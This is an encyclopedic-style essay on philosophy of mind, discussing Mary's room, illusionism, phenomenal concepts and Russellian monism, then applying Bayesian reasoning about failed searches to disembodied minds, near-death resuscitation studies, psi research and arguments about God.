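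David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow agree that Mary gains something important but deny that it is knowledge of a fact. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), Lewis identifies knowing what an experience is like with the ability to remember, imagine and recognise it. Someone can likewise know all the physics of bicycles without being able to ride one. Lewis also imagines a device that recognises patterns by comparing them with templates, which it can make only from patterns it has been exposed to. If we stored a complete description of a new pattern in the device, it would still be unable to recognise the pattern, although it would lack no information.

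This neatly explains why no lecture could have helped Mary, and it removes the premise that she learns something about other people. Jackson objected that she seems to gain more than abilities. Suppose that after seeing the tomato she remembers a lecture about whether we can know what goes on in other minds. She starts to worry that other people's experiences may be nothing like hers, but eventually decides that they are similar. Her abilities to remember, imagine and recognise red stay the same throughout, so Jackson concluded that her worry must be about whether she has learned a fact about other people.

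Other critics have looked for cases in which someone has the abilities without the knowledge, or the knowledge without the abilities. Earl Conee describes Martha, who is very good at visualising a shade between two she has seen. She knows burgundy red and fire red, and somebody tells her that cherry red is halfway between them. She can now imagine cherry red, but until she does, she doesn't know what it is like. Lewis could answer that Martha still can't remember or recognise cherry red, though some critics have offered counterexamples involving those abilities too.

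Martine Nida-Rümelin's example of Marianna is more telling. Like Mary, Marianna grows up without seeing colours. She then moves to a house with coloured furniture and abstract paintings, but no windows or pictures of landscapes. She can now remember, imagine and recognise red, blue, green and yellow, but if someone shows her four coloured slides and asks which looks like a clear sky, she may not know. She finds out when she goes outside, and what she learns certainly looks like a fact.

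A physicalist can reply that Marianna could have found the answer without going outside, by scanning her own brain while she looked at each slide and comparing the results with what she knows about people who look at the sky. This is a good reply, but a physicalist who gives it accepts that she has a new way of thinking about colour experiences, which she can use to ask questions and form true or false beliefs. That goes beyond what the ability hypothesis allows and naturally suggests that she has acquired a special concept.

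### Jackson's change of mind

Jackson himself no longer accepts the knowledge argument. In *Mind and Illusion*, he writes that most philosophers who have to choose between science and intuition choose science, and that he has "capitulated". He had originally combined the argument with epiphenomenalism, the view that the qualities of experience have no physical effects. This was awkward because it implies that what Mary discovers about red cannot be what makes her exclaim when she sees the tomato.

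His new account starts from the claim that experiences represent the world as being a certain way. When Mary sees the tomato, her experience represents it as red, but redness is not a quality of the experience itself. A belief in fairies represents small winged creatures, but physicalists don't have to find such creatures in the brain or anywhere else. Similarly, physicalists have to explain how a brain state can represent something as red, but they don't have to find redness in the brain.

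Jackson also tries to explain why colour seems non-physical. If colour vision evolved to help animals find food, it detects a complicated pattern in how edible things reflect light compared with the forest around them. Detecting such a pattern would normally take a lot of measurement and comparison, but we see colour at a glance, as we see that a ball is round. So we take colour for a simple feature of the surface, and since physicists find no such feature there, we conclude that it must be non-physical.

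Since we can also believe that a tomato is red with our eyes shut, Jackson needs to explain why seeing it feels like something. He says visual experiences represent a great deal at once, in parts we cannot separate, since nothing can look round without looking some colour, even if only grey. They also represent things immediately, represent the object as acting on us, and play a special part in changing our beliefs. Jackson thinks a state with all these features is bound to have a feel. Mary has never had such an experience of red, and he takes knowing what it is like to be the ability to recognise, imagine and remember it. He therefore agrees with Lewis and Nemirow, though he cannot see how anyone could have known they were right without this theory of experience.

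Closer to Truth's *Jackson's Representationalism and the Knowledge Argument* reports Torin Alter's reply that the problem comes back as the question of whether Mary, in her room, could deduce what it is like to represent something as red in this rich and immediate way. If she couldn't, the problem remains. Jackson has to say that she could, but his list of features doesn't make this obvious.

Jackson's conversion to physicalism doesn't refute his argument against it, though it is sometimes treated as if it did. He says that for some time he was confident that the arguments against physicalism went wrong somewhere, but hadn't settled on where. He changed his mind because of the scientific case for physicalism, so his conversion isn't additional evidence for it.

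### Illusionism

Dennett and Frankish go further than Jackson. They think the qualities that seem to make experience so hard to explain do not exist. Frankish compares consciousness to a man who seems to move objects with his mind. The best plan would be to find out how he creates that impression, rather than to revise physics to make room for his powers or look for some ordinary force that he uses. Frankish thinks we should likewise ask how the brain leads people to believe that their experiences have indescribable private qualities. This is one of Chalmers's easy problems, because it concerns what people believe and say.

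On this view, a zombie would be no different from us. It would have the same beliefs about its experiences, for the same reasons, and would be wrong in the same ways. Dennett concludes that people who claim to conceive of zombies haven't thought hard enough about what a complete physical copy could do. The view also implies that Mary can't learn about the special quality of other people's experiences, because experiences have no such quality.

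Chalmers takes this strategy seriously, but he thinks it works only for outside observers. If scientists could fully explain why a man says he is in pain, other people might have no further reason to believe in his pain, but his own belief in it doesn't rest on what he says. Kripke's point about pain makes illusionism harder to accept. We can normally explain an illusion by distinguishing how things appear from how they are, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. If a man seems to himself to be in agony, it is hard to see what it would mean to tell him that he isn't.

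Illusionists answer that by "seems" they mean only that the man is disposed to judge that he has an experience with a certain private quality, and that this judgment can be wrong. They don't deny that he is in a terrible state. They can also use an objection to epiphenomenalism. If causal closure is true, philosophers would have written the same sentences about the hard problem whether or not experiences had non-physical qualities, which is a good reason to be suspicious of those sentences.

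It doesn't show that the qualities are unreal. Chalmers admits that the debate usually ends in a clash of intuitions, and he thinks his own is so widely shared that rejecting it would take exceptionally strong arguments. Illusionism completely avoids both the Mary and zombie arguments, but most people are more certain that they have experiences, in the sense illusionists deny, than of any argument for physicalism.

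### A fact under two descriptions

Most physicalists who write about Mary agree that she learns something and that zombies are conceivable, but deny that either point shows that experiences are non-physical. Someone may know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is, although both are Venus and the fact is the same. Similarly, Mary may know all about a certain brain state from her books, then have that state herself and think "So *this* is what it's like", without realising that she is thinking about the same state.

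Physicalists such as Brian Loar and David Papineau explain this by proposing that we have special concepts of experience, called phenomenal concepts. On Loar's account, having the phenomenal concept of red means being able to recognise the experience of red when one has it. Papineau once suggested that we think about the experience by calling up an example of it in imagination, much as we mention a word by quoting it. On either account, someone who has never seen red can't have the concept, and nobody can get from a description of nerve cells to such a thought by logic alone. So there would be an epistemic gap even if physicalism were true.

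Papineau adds that such gaps are common and harmless. Even if we knew all the physical facts, stated in physical terms, we could not deduce that Tully (the Roman orator Cicero) had brown hair, because we can understand the name "Tully" without knowing which of the people described is him. Nobody concludes from this that Tully was non-physical.

One objection is that two ways of thinking about a thing normally depend on two of its properties. For example, we can think of Venus as the bright object in the morning sky or the one in the evening sky. If Mary thinks of a brain state by how it feels, the feeling looks like a second property of the brain state, and the argument can start again with that property. Loar answered that phenomenal concepts are direct. On his view, the experience itself triggers the concept, so we do not pick out the experience by a further property.

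Chalmers's objection is more general. He thinks that someone who knew every physical fact could work out that water is H2O, by finding out which substance fills the lakes and falls as rain, but could not work out that pain is a brain state. Physicalists therefore have to accept this identity as a basic principle that nothing else explains, he argues. He says the only other such principles in science are fundamental laws, which connect distinct things. He suspects that physicalists are calling a psychophysical law an identity.

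Jackson kept a similar objection after he became a physicalist. We say that the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its molecules because we already understand temperature as whatever makes thermometers rise, skin feel hot and so on. Without that understanding, discovering that molecular energy does all these things would give us no reason to identify the two, and we could just as well conclude that gases have no temperature. He thinks physicalists who say that experience can't be deduced from physical facts, even in principle, have lost their reason for believing in experience. This is too hasty, because people feel pain, which gives them a reason to believe in it that they don't have for temperature. But the objection shows that physicalists can't argue that pain is a brain state in quite the way that physicists argue that temperature is molecular energy.

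Chalmers's best-known objection is a dilemma about the special concepts. Suppose that people have some psychological feature, F, such as Loar's recognitional concepts, that explains why they can't deduce experience from physical facts. We can then ask whether a physical copy of us without F is conceivable.

- If it is conceivable, then F can't be deduced from the physical facts, and physicalists have explained one gap by means of another.
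- If it isn't conceivable, then zombies have F too. But a zombie Mary who left her room would not discover what red is like, because there is nothing it is like for her to see red. So F can't be enough to explain what happens to the real Mary.

Physicalists have answers to both halves. Some accept that F can't be deduced when we describe it in terms of experience, but say their theory predicts that the same gap will reappear here. Others accept that a zombie Mary would have F, but deny that she would be worse off than the real one. She would have a concept for a state she had never been in before, and she would be just as impressed by it. If we call her discovery empty, we are assuming that experience is something more than these physical states, which is the point in dispute.

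The dilemma is therefore unlikely to persuade a committed physicalist, and special concepts are equally unlikely to persuade someone who is sure that zombies are possible. Special concepts still help physicalists modestly, because if there would be an epistemic gap whether or not physicalism is true, the gap is much weaker evidence against physicalism than it first appears.

### Vitalism and the hope of closing the gap

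Other physicalists think scientists will eventually close the gap. Patricia Churchland argues that our present inability to imagine how consciousness could be physical is only a fact about our psychology. Robert Van Gulick thinks zombies will stop being conceivable once we have a good explanation of consciousness. Thomas Nagel has compared us with the earliest Greek philosophers, who could not have understood how matter could be energy.

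Chalmers replies that more science of the same kind would not help, for three reasons:

1. Physical theories describe only structure and dynamics, that is, how things are arranged and how they change.
2. From facts about structure and dynamics, we can deduce only more facts about structure and dynamics.
3. Facts about what experiences are like are not facts about structure and dynamics.

Relativity and quantum mechanics were revolutionary, but they gave physicists new structures and dynamics. This seems to be the kind of general reason McClelland asked for. The first two claims are plausible, though some philosophers think we may lack concepts or facts that would change the picture. Lewis and the illusionists reject the third. They think that once we understand everything a pain does, including how it makes us believe that something has been left out, there will be nothing left to understand.

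They often support this by comparing consciousness with life. Vitalists thought that no physical mechanism could account for living things. Dennett imagines one of them admitting that biologists can explain growth, reproduction and self-repair, but insisting that they still haven't explained life itself. We would think this silly, and Dennett thinks future generations will think the same of the hard problem.

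The comparison with vitalism holds in one important respect. Vitalists could not see how ordinary matter could build an embryo from an egg, and they wrongly concluded that it couldn't. Nobody could have guessed the structure of DNA or how cells use it just by thinking about what matter is like. So when people can't see how the brain could produce an experience, that is not strong evidence that it couldn't.

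But Chalmers argues that actual vitalists did not reason like Dennett's imaginary one. They agreed that what needed explaining was what living things do, such as grow and reproduce. Broad, for example, thought that being alive means behaving in certain ways, but he made no such claim about smells. The vitalists doubted that physical mechanisms could do these things, and the doubt went away when biologists found the mechanisms. Hardly anyone today doubts that the brain can do what people do when they are conscious, so biologists' success with life is a precedent for solving the easy problems.

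Paul Churchland compared consciousness to light instead of life. He suggested that someone in Goethe's time might have argued that no physical theory could explain luminescence. Chalmers replies that the only thing such a theory could have seemed to leave out is what it is like to see light, which is the original problem of explaining experience.

Dennett can still say that his imaginary vitalist would have been as sure of an extra fact as Chalmers is. But each of us seems to have evidence of pain beyond what people in pain do, because we have been in pain, whereas nobody has evidence of life beyond what living things do. An illusionist will say that our evidence of pain is misleading, but the history of biology does not show this, so she needs a separate argument.

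### Russellian monism

Some philosophers accept Chalmers's claim that physical theories describe only structure and dynamics, and use it to look for a position between physicalism and dualism. Bertrand Russell pointed out that physicists tell us how things are related to one another and to us, but not what they are like in themselves. For example, they describe mass by how it makes things resist acceleration. Similarly, the rules of chess specify how a bishop moves but not whether it is made of wood or ivory. Russellian monists suggest that the basic constituents of the world have an inner nature that physicists don't describe, and that consciousness comes from it.

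On a panpsychist version, the inner nature of an electron is a very simple kind of experience. On another version, such inner natures are protophenomenal, meaning that they aren't experiences themselves, but many of them in a suitable arrangement make up an experience.

Russellian monists can explain why Mary learns something, because her books described only structure and dynamics. They can also explain why we seem to conceive of zombies, because we are conceiving of a world with the same structure as ours but a different inner nature, or none. Chalmers notes that whether this counts as a physical copy of our world is mostly a matter of terminology. The view's advantage over other alternatives to physicalism is that it is compatible with causal closure without leaving experience without causal effects, because inner natures do the causing that physicists describe from the outside. When a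 man pulls his hand out of ice water, his ache helps move it, and this does not require any nerve cell to fire when physiologists would not expect it to.

Whether Russellian monists are physicalists depends on the definition of physicalism. Montero and Papineau would count protophenomenal natures as physical, since they are not mental, but would exclude the version of the view in which electrons have basic experiences. Structuralists would exclude both versions. Chalmers says Russellian monism arguably fits the letter of physicalism but shares the spirit of its opponents.

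The most serious difficulty for Russellian monism is the combination problem, which goes back to William James. He imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However hard each man thinks about his own word, nobody thinks the whole sentence. Similarly, it is hard to see how the tiny experiences of billions of particles could add up to one person's experience of a sunset. If we can conceive of all the tiny experiences without the person's experience, Russellian monism also faces a conceivability argument.

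The protophenomenal version may avoid this, but only because nobody knows what protophenomenal natures are like. Chalmers thinks our ignorance is no reason to reject the view, since we have no argument that such natures *couldn't* make up an experience, whereas he thinks we have one for structure and dynamics. But because of that ignorance, no one has deduced an experience from protophenomenal natures, any more than from nerve cells. Experiments are unlikely to help, because Russellian monists can accept every equation in physics and so predict the same observations as physicalists.

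## What the absence of evidence for non-physical minds shows

Physicalists, Russellian monists and dualists who accept closure all expect the same results from experiments on the brain. But many people also believe in minds that have no brain at all, such as ghosts, souls that outlive their bodies, and God. Some physicalists think that our failure to find any such mind is good evidence for their own view. The argument runs as follows:

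1. Every mind that anyone has identified belonged to a creature with a working brain.
2. If there were minds without brains, we would probably have found some by now.
3. So there are probably no minds without brains.

The conclusion is weaker than physicalism, because a property dualist can accept it. The argument depends mainly on the second step. Failing to find something gives us reason to doubt that it exists only if we had a fair chance of finding it.

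### When finding nothing is evidence

Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, although a common reply is the motto that it is not. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, mentions that Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used the motto in 2002 about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and that the astronomer Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life on other planets. But a bear that walked past a cabin in fresh snow would leave tracks, so if there are no tracks, there has probably been no bear. Similarly, in "Silver Blaze", Sherlock Holmes concludes that an intruder was someone the dog knew because it did not bark in the night.

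Stephens uses probability to explain why the motto fails. Suppose the chance of seeing tracks outside the cabin is 0.8 if a bear has visited and 0.1 if none has, since other animals leave similar marks. Seeing tracks is then evidence of a bear. The chance of seeing no tracks is then 0.2 if a bear has visited and 0.9 if none has, so seeing no tracks is evidence that there was no bear. Whatever the exact numbers, if tracks are more likely with a bear than without one, their absence is evidence against a bear. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls this the "risk principle": an experiment that could support a hypothesis could also count against it.

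The reasoning holds only if the person looking isn't already certain that a bear came, tracks are more likely with a bear than without one, and she takes into account everything she knows. If a friend sharing her cabin sweeps away every bear track he finds, she will see no tracks whether or not a bear has visited, so their absence is no evidence either way. The same is true if she never looks outside. Similarly, if nobody has checked whether a drug has harmful side effects, the lack of reports isn't even slight evidence that it is safe.

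Taken literally, then, the motto is false whenever somebody has made a genuine search. According to Strevens, Sober thinks we should read it as saying that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence. Sober's example is fossils. If two species share an ancestor, we would expect some intermediate creatures to have existed, and a fossil of one would be evidence of the shared ancestor. Failing to find such a fossil on an expedition is therefore some evidence against a shared ancestor. But the evidence is slight, because very few animals become fossils and palaeontologists find very few of those fossils.

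### How much a failed search counts

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a mouse is in your kitchen. You set traps that would catch a mouse nine times out of ten and never catch anything else, and in the morning they are empty. The chance of empty traps was 0.1 if there was a mouse and 1 if there wasn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1. Multiplying your original odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio gives 0.1 to 1, so your credence that there is a mouse falls from 0.5 to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09.

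Suppose that instead of setting traps you glanced into the kitchen once, with only a 0.01 chance of spotting a mouse if there was one. The likelihood ratio of seeing nothing is 0.99. Your credence falls from 0.5 to 0.99 divided by 1.99, or about 0.497, so you have hardly any reason to change your mind.

A failed search counts more strongly against a hypothesis the more likely the search was to succeed if the hypothesis were true. If that chance was *d*, the failure multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by 1 − *d*. A search with a 90 percent chance of success cuts the odds by 90 percent when it fails, and a search with a 1 percent chance cuts them by 1 percent. Someone whose credence was *p* before the search should have a credence of *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*) after it fails.

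Many weak searches can add up to stronger evidence. If each glance has an independent 0.01 chance of spotting a mouse that is there, a hundred glances that find nothing would lower your credence that it's there from 0.5 to about 0.27. But the glances have to be independent. If the mouse is behind the refrigerator and you always look from the door, later glances add nothing to the first.

Strevens's main worry is that people often can't agree on *d*. The chance of finding an intermediate fossil depends on where the animal lived, what ate it, how its remains might have fossilized, and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Palaeontologists with different opinions about these things will agree that a failed dig counts against the animal's existence, but not about how much. They can't tell whether it probably never existed or nobody has looked hard enough. Strevens suggests that statisticians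 use the motto to mean that absence of evidence is usually not *objective* evidence of absence, because its strength depends on opinions that scientists don't share.

By contrast, if the expedition finds a fossil, everyone should conclude that the animal existed, whatever they thought of the chances beforehand, because an animal that never existed can't leave one. Strevens admits that his reading has the extreme consequence that a failed search, however long, is never scientific evidence that something does not exist, unless it has covered everywhere the thing could be. He offers this reading as an interpretation of the motto and does not defend it.

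Requiring agreement on the exact chance of finding evidence seems to go too far. People can disagree about the exact chance of seeing a bear's tracks in fresh snow if one had passed and still agree that it is at least 0.9, which is enough for most purposes. Failed searches are hard to interpret when reasonable estimates of the chance run from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Brewer adds, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, that scientists who study the distant past often treat absence as evidence even when they had little hope of finding anything. Brewer thinks this is legitimate because it leads them to investigate their background assumptions, such as how likely the evidence was to survive. For minds without a brain or any other body, those assumptions are about what such minds would do.

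### Which minds we could find

We learn about other people's minds from what they say and do, and they need bodies to say and do it. So we would expect the minds we have identified to have bodies. In 1939 the physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who studies sea life with a net whose holes are two inches wide. The scientist concludes from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long. The catch is no evidence for this, because the net could not have caught smaller creatures even if the sea was full of them. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, meaning that the way people collect observations limits what they can observe.

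When an onlooker objects, Eddington's scientist replies that whatever his net can't catch isn't fish. Someone could defend the first step of the argument in the same way, by refusing to call anything a mind unless it has a brain. That would make the step true by definition, but we would learn nothing from it about what exists.

We can detect more than this comparison suggests, because we can recognise a mind without seeing a body. We know that someone wrote an anonymous letter, and astronomers who listen for radio signals from other planets hope to recognise intelligent beings they never see. If a voice with no speaker regularly answered questions, told us things that nobody knew and turned out to be right, most people would eventually conclude that it belonged to a mind. So we could find detached minds if they acted on the world in noticeable ways, but we would miss any that did nothing.

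Your own mind is the one mind you can identify without observing its behaviour, and it goes with a brain. It is hard to see why this should avoid the selection effect, because you would have to regard yourself as a random draw from a collection that may include detached minds. If you were such a draw, and half of all minds were detached, you would have had only an even chance of having a body, so having one would favour the view that all minds have bodies by 2 to 1. But if detached minds are the souls of people who have died, we would expect everyone to start out with a body, so your having one would not be evidence against them.

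It is therefore important to separate several hypotheses that people often group together as "non-physical minds". Suppose someone starts with equal credence in four of them. Researchers then run a search with a 0.9 chance of finding any detached minds that act in noticeable ways, and they find nothing.

| Hypothesis | Chance that the search would find a detached mind | Credence before | Credence after |
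|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | 0 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Property dualism or strong emergence | 0 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Detached minds that do nothing noticeable | 0 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Detached minds that act in noticeable ways | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The failed search for minds without brains is strong evidence that there are none, but it supports physicalism no more than it supports property dualism, because property dualists and strong emergentists never expected to find an experience without a brain. The absence of ghosts doesn't count against Chalmers's property dualism, and anyone who argues that it does has misunderstood his view.

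Even substance dualism partly survives this lack of evidence. Descartes's view that a mind *could* exist without its body doesn't imply that any mind we can observe does. A substance dualist might say that souls work only through brains in this life and leave the physical world afterwards. On this view, if souls move nerve cells during life, physiologists could find signs of this in the brain, but nobody would expect to find a soul on its own.

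"Noticeable" also covers a wide range. A spirit that answered questions every Friday would be easy to find, but one that moved a single stone a million years ago would be practically impossible to find. No search could count against the suggestion that detached minds hide whenever investigators arrive. But if someone thought of it only after the searches failed, it matters how likely it seemed beforehand that there would be minds that act on the world and always hide from investigators. Presumably that was much less likely than there being detached minds of some kind.

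### Hidden pictures and stopped hearts

Medical researchers have tried to test directly whether minds can leave their bodies. When someone's heart stops, blood stops flowing to the brain and the person loses consciousness within seconds. About one in ten patients whom doctors revive later describe a near-death experience, which may include deep peace, a tunnel, a bright light, or a view of their own body from above. A patient who really saw the room from the ceiling might be able to describe things that can't be seen from the bed.

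Individual stories of this kind are hard to assess. Psi Encyclopedia's *AWARE NDE Studies*, a page from the Society for Psychical Research, mentions a study of 344 heart patients published in 2001 by Pim van Lommel and colleagues. One man accurately recalled seeing his dentures at a time when his brain was supposedly not working. But a patient may hear or feel what is happening, guess the rest from hospital dramas, or learn it from a nurse afterwards.

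Parnia, Spearpoint and colleagues (2014), in *AWARE-AWAreness during REsuscitation*, tried to exclude such explanations. They fitted about 1,000 shelves in 15 hospitals in Britain, the United States and Austria, in areas where they expected doctors to revive patients. Each shelf held a picture, such as an animal or a newspaper headline, visible only from near the ceiling. They also put a triangle on the underside to identify patients who had simply opened their eyes and looked up.

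Between 2008 and 2012 the hospitals recorded 2,060 cardiac arrests. Of the 330 patients who survived, 140 gave a first interview and 101 a second. Nine had memories that counted as near-death experiences on a standard questionnaire, and two of the nine also remembered seeing or hearing their own resuscitation.

One of the two was a 57-year-old man who remembered looking down from a top corner of the room. He described an automated voice saying "shock the patient" and a stocky, bald man in blue scrubs and a blue hat. His medical records confirmed that the staff had used a defibrillator with an automated voice. From how these machines work, the researchers estimated that he was aware for up to three minutes of the arrest. In its announcement, *World's largest near death experiences study* (2014), the University of Southampton said that such memories may in some cases correspond with actual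 events.

The man's account is interesting, but the defibrillator spoke aloud, and he met the bald man the next day. The staff were also pressing on his chest, which keeps some blood moving through the brain. *What happens in the brain when we die?* notes that the researchers did not specifically exclude memories that patients put together afterwards from expectations or earlier knowledge.

Neither of the two patients could have seen a hidden picture, because staff treated both in places without the shelves that held the pictures. Of the cardiac arrests in the study, 78 percent happened in rooms without a shelf. The fact that nobody reported a hidden picture is therefore no evidence against detached minds. The likelihood ratio is 1, because these two patients would have reported no picture whether they had been looking down from the ceiling or dreaming.

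In a second study, AWARE II, researchers brought the pictures to the patients. The Health Research Authority's *AWARE II* page describes a plan to study 900 to 1,500 people. When someone's heart stopped, research staff would bring a tablet computer displaying pictures facing upwards and play sounds through headphones. *AWAreness during REsuscitation* (Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues, 2023) reported the results from 25 hospitals. Of 567 patients, 53 survived and 28 completed interviews. Eleven of those interviewed had memories or perceptions suggesting they had been conscious, and six described what the researchers call a recalled experience of death, which resembles a typical near-death experience.

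Nobody identified the picture. One person identified the sounds but may have been guessing, since according to the Psi Encyclopedia nobody consciously remembered hearing them. Headphones deliver sounds to the patient's own ears, so hearing them would be a sign of a partly working brain, not of a mind near the ceiling. Even a correct answer about the picture could have been luck, because someone guessing from a set of ten has a one in ten chance of being right. A patient's description of the picture without any options to choose from would be much stronger evidence.

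The researchers also recorded patients' brain activity during resuscitation. Brain oxygen levels were very low, averaging 43 percent compared with a normal 60 to 80, but electrical activity of a kind that accompanies consciousness sometimes appeared as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation. According to the Psi Encyclopedia, Parnia and his colleagues see a need to consider alternatives to the idea that the mind is purely a product of the brain. Their own recordings seem to make that less necessary. If the brain can start working again during resuscitation, a patient who remembers an experience from that time may have had it while their brain was working.

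Researchers in Vienna who had taken part in the first study continued on their own for seven more years. *Lapses of the Heart* (Sterz, Berger and colleagues, 2023) describes how they fixed a notebook computer above one emergency bed, with its screen facing the ceiling. The screen switched between 29 pictures at unpredictable intervals. The main interviewer had never seen the pictures, and the team did not check which one had been showing until the study was over.

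Sterz and colleagues interviewed 126 patients, and only one said anything that might have referred to a picture. A 79-year-old woman remembered a field of pink flowers like water lilies and praised the staff for displaying it for her. When the team later checked the computer's records, the picture above her bed had been nothing like that. The researchers write that this vindicates the view that consciousness depends solely on the brain. That conclusion is much too strong to draw from one patient, who said the flowers were her first impression as she was waking up and did not claim to have seen them from above.

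Of the 20 patients with detailed memories, 11 (55 percent) had received help within about a minute, compared with 23 percent of the others. We would expect this difference if the experiences depended on how much blood was reaching the brain, and would expect it less if the mind could see and think without the brain's help. A dualist could reply that the brain still has to store the memory for the patient to report it later.

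Surgeons repairing large blood vessels sometimes cool a patient's body to about 20°C and then stop the circulation. Because they plan this, researchers can prepare tests in advance. Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, studied 36 such patients, using a tablet that displayed a picture and headphones that repeated "apple, pear, banana". The tablet worked properly in 29 operations. None of the 35 patients they interviewed afterwards remembered the picture or the words. When asked for any three fruits, three patients named the three in the recording. The researchers treat this as a possible sign of unconscious learning, but apples, pears and bananas are among the first fruits many people would think of.

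How much these failures should lower someone's credence that patients really see from the ceiling depends mostly on how many people who remembered looking down had a hidden picture to see. There were none in the first study, at most one in Vienna, and at most six in AWARE II, assuming that everyone with a recalled experience of death looked down. Ross and colleagues mention none. Suppose that someone who really was near the ceiling would have a one in three chance of noticing the picture and remembering it, since most people would be more interested in the doctors working on their body. A credence of 0.5 should then fall to about 0.06 with seven such patients and to 0.4 with one, and it shouldn't change with none. Strevens's worry applies here, because people who accept every number in these studies can still disagree about how much the failures count.

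A success would be much easier to interpret. If several patients described hidden pictures in detail, and nobody could have told them what the pictures showed, even people who disagree about the chances would have to take the result very seriously, but so far this hasn't happened.

### Telepathy and messages from the dead

Parapsychologists look for what they call psi, which includes telepathy and knowledge of the future. Unlike the hospital researchers, many of them say they have found it. According to The Psychologist, Etzel Cardeña, a professor at Lund University, examined more than 750 studies for a 2018 review in *American Psychologist*. Lund University quotes his conclusion that the evidence provides "cumulative support for the reality of psi" and is comparable to the evidence for established effects in psychology.

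The best-known experiments use the ganzfeld, a mild form of sensory deprivation. One person relaxes with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes and a hissing noise in the ears, while somebody in another room looks at a picture and tries to transmit it. The first person then picks the most likely match from four pictures, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. In 2010 Lance Storm and colleagues combined 29 such studies and found a success rate of about 32 percent. But a 1999 analysis of 30 other studies, by Julie Milton and Richard Wiseman, had found almost no effect.

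Psi Encyclopedia's *Meta-Analysis in Parapsychology* describes the dispute from the parapsychologists' side. Sceptics suspect that researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Parapsychologists answer that they publish null results and have calculated how many missing studies it would take to cancel the effect. According to the page, the apparent success of psi research has made some sceptics doubt the value of combining studies at all.

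Reber and Alcock reject the conclusion on more general grounds in *Why parapsychological claims cannot be true*, arguing that psi would contradict well-established physics, so the experimental results must have some other explanation. The NeuroLogica Blog attacks Cardeña's use of quantum mechanics to make psi seem plausible. Cardeña repeated his conclusion in Essentia Foundation's *The evidence for the most compelling psi phenomena* (2026), where he calls dismissing psi without looking at the data "as unscientific as you can get".

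Cardeña is right that nobody should give psi a credence of exactly 0, since no evidence could change that. But his comparison with the rest of psychology also weakens the case for psi. In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests of the idea that using willpower on one task leaves people with less for the next, and found a substantial effect. When 23 laboratories repeated one of the experiments in 2016 using an agreed method, the effect almost disappeared. Small positive results across many studies are therefore fairly likely even when there is no real effect, so the likelihood ratio in favour of psi is much lower than it looks.

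If telepathy turned out to be real, and physicists could explain it only by basic mental forces, it would count against physicalism. It still would not show that anyone can think without a brain, since everyone in the ganzfeld experiments that test for telepathy has one.

Apparent messages from the dead would be more relevant, but the philosopher Michael Sudduth argues that they support life after death only with further assumptions. For example, we would expect a medium to be able to pass on a family secret if the dead keep their memories, want to talk to their relatives and can do so through mediums, but surviving death doesn't by itself imply any of these things.

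The same point applies to people who treat the silence of the dead as evidence that nobody survives death. They assume that the dead could get in touch, and would if they could. Neither side can ignore such assumptions when they weaken its case. If people survive death and these assumptions hold, we should expect frequent and accurate messages. The lack of well-attested ones is good evidence against survival combined with the assumptions, but much weaker evidence against survival alone.

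### Russell's teapot

People who believe there are no detached minds may feel they don't need to search for any, because the burden of proof is on those who say there are. In a 1952 article, Bertrand Russell imagined claiming that a china teapot orbits the sun between the Earth and Mars and is too small for our telescopes to reveal. Nobody could prove him wrong, but he would be talking nonsense if he then said that people had no right to doubt it.

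Russell's teapot shows that we shouldn't believe in detached minds just because nobody has disproved them, but it doesn't follow that we should believe there are none. We reject the teapot because of what we know about teapots, not because astronomers haven't seen it, since they would see nothing either way. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a Christian, made this point in a 2014 interview. As far as we know, a teapot could be in orbit only if somebody had launched it, and we would probably have heard about that.

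The case against detached minds that do nothing noticeable therefore depends on whether we have similar background knowledge. Physicalists can point out that our own minds depend closely on our brains, which makes it hard to see what a human mind would be like without one. This is a good reason to doubt that human minds survive the death of the brain, but it is less relevant to minds that never had a body. They can also appeal to simplicity if they can show that simpler accounts of what exists are more likely to be true.

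The phrase "burden of proof" comes from the law, where a court has to reach a verdict even when it can't tell whether someone is guilty, and most of us would rather free a guilty person than jail an innocent one. Nobody has to reach a verdict about detached minds by a certain date, so someone who has no evidence either way can simply say so. In ordinary argument, the burden falls on anyone who makes a claim, including the claim that there are no detached minds. People who deny that detached minds exist therefore need an argument, while people who merely decline to believe in them don't.

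### A mind without a body

The most important detached mind in the history of philosophy is God, as most Jews, Christians and Muslims understand Him. An old argument against such a being starts from the minds we know. In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the character Philo observes that in our experience thought affects matter only when it is joined to a body, and that no animal can directly move anything except its own limbs. He thinks this counts against the idea that a mind without a body arranged the universe.

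Philo's observation is still true, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The billions of minds we know of are not independent cases, because they all belong to animals that evolved on one planet from common ancestors. If someone examined every swan in Europe and found them all white, she would have good reason to expect the next European swan to be white, but little reason to expect the same in Australia, where most swans are black. A mind that existed before there was any matter would differ even more from the minds we have observed than Australian swans do from European ones.

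Melnyk makes a more careful argument, accepting that God and physical human minds could both exist. If a mind is whatever does a certain job, brains might do that job in us and something non-physical might do it in God. But if we knew that human minds were non-physical, we would have examples of minds that work without any physical basis, and it would be easier to believe in another, much greater one. If human minds are physical, belief in God loses this support.

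The risk principle implies that losing the support of dualism must also lower the probability of God's existence. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 in dualism about human minds, and thinks the probability of a bodiless God is 0.4 if dualism is true and 0.2 if it is false. Her overall credence in God is then 0.3 × 0.4 plus 0.7 × 0.2, which is 0.26. If she becomes convinced that human minds are physical, her credence in God should fall to 0.2. The drop is small, and its size depends on how much more probable she thought God would be if dualism were true.

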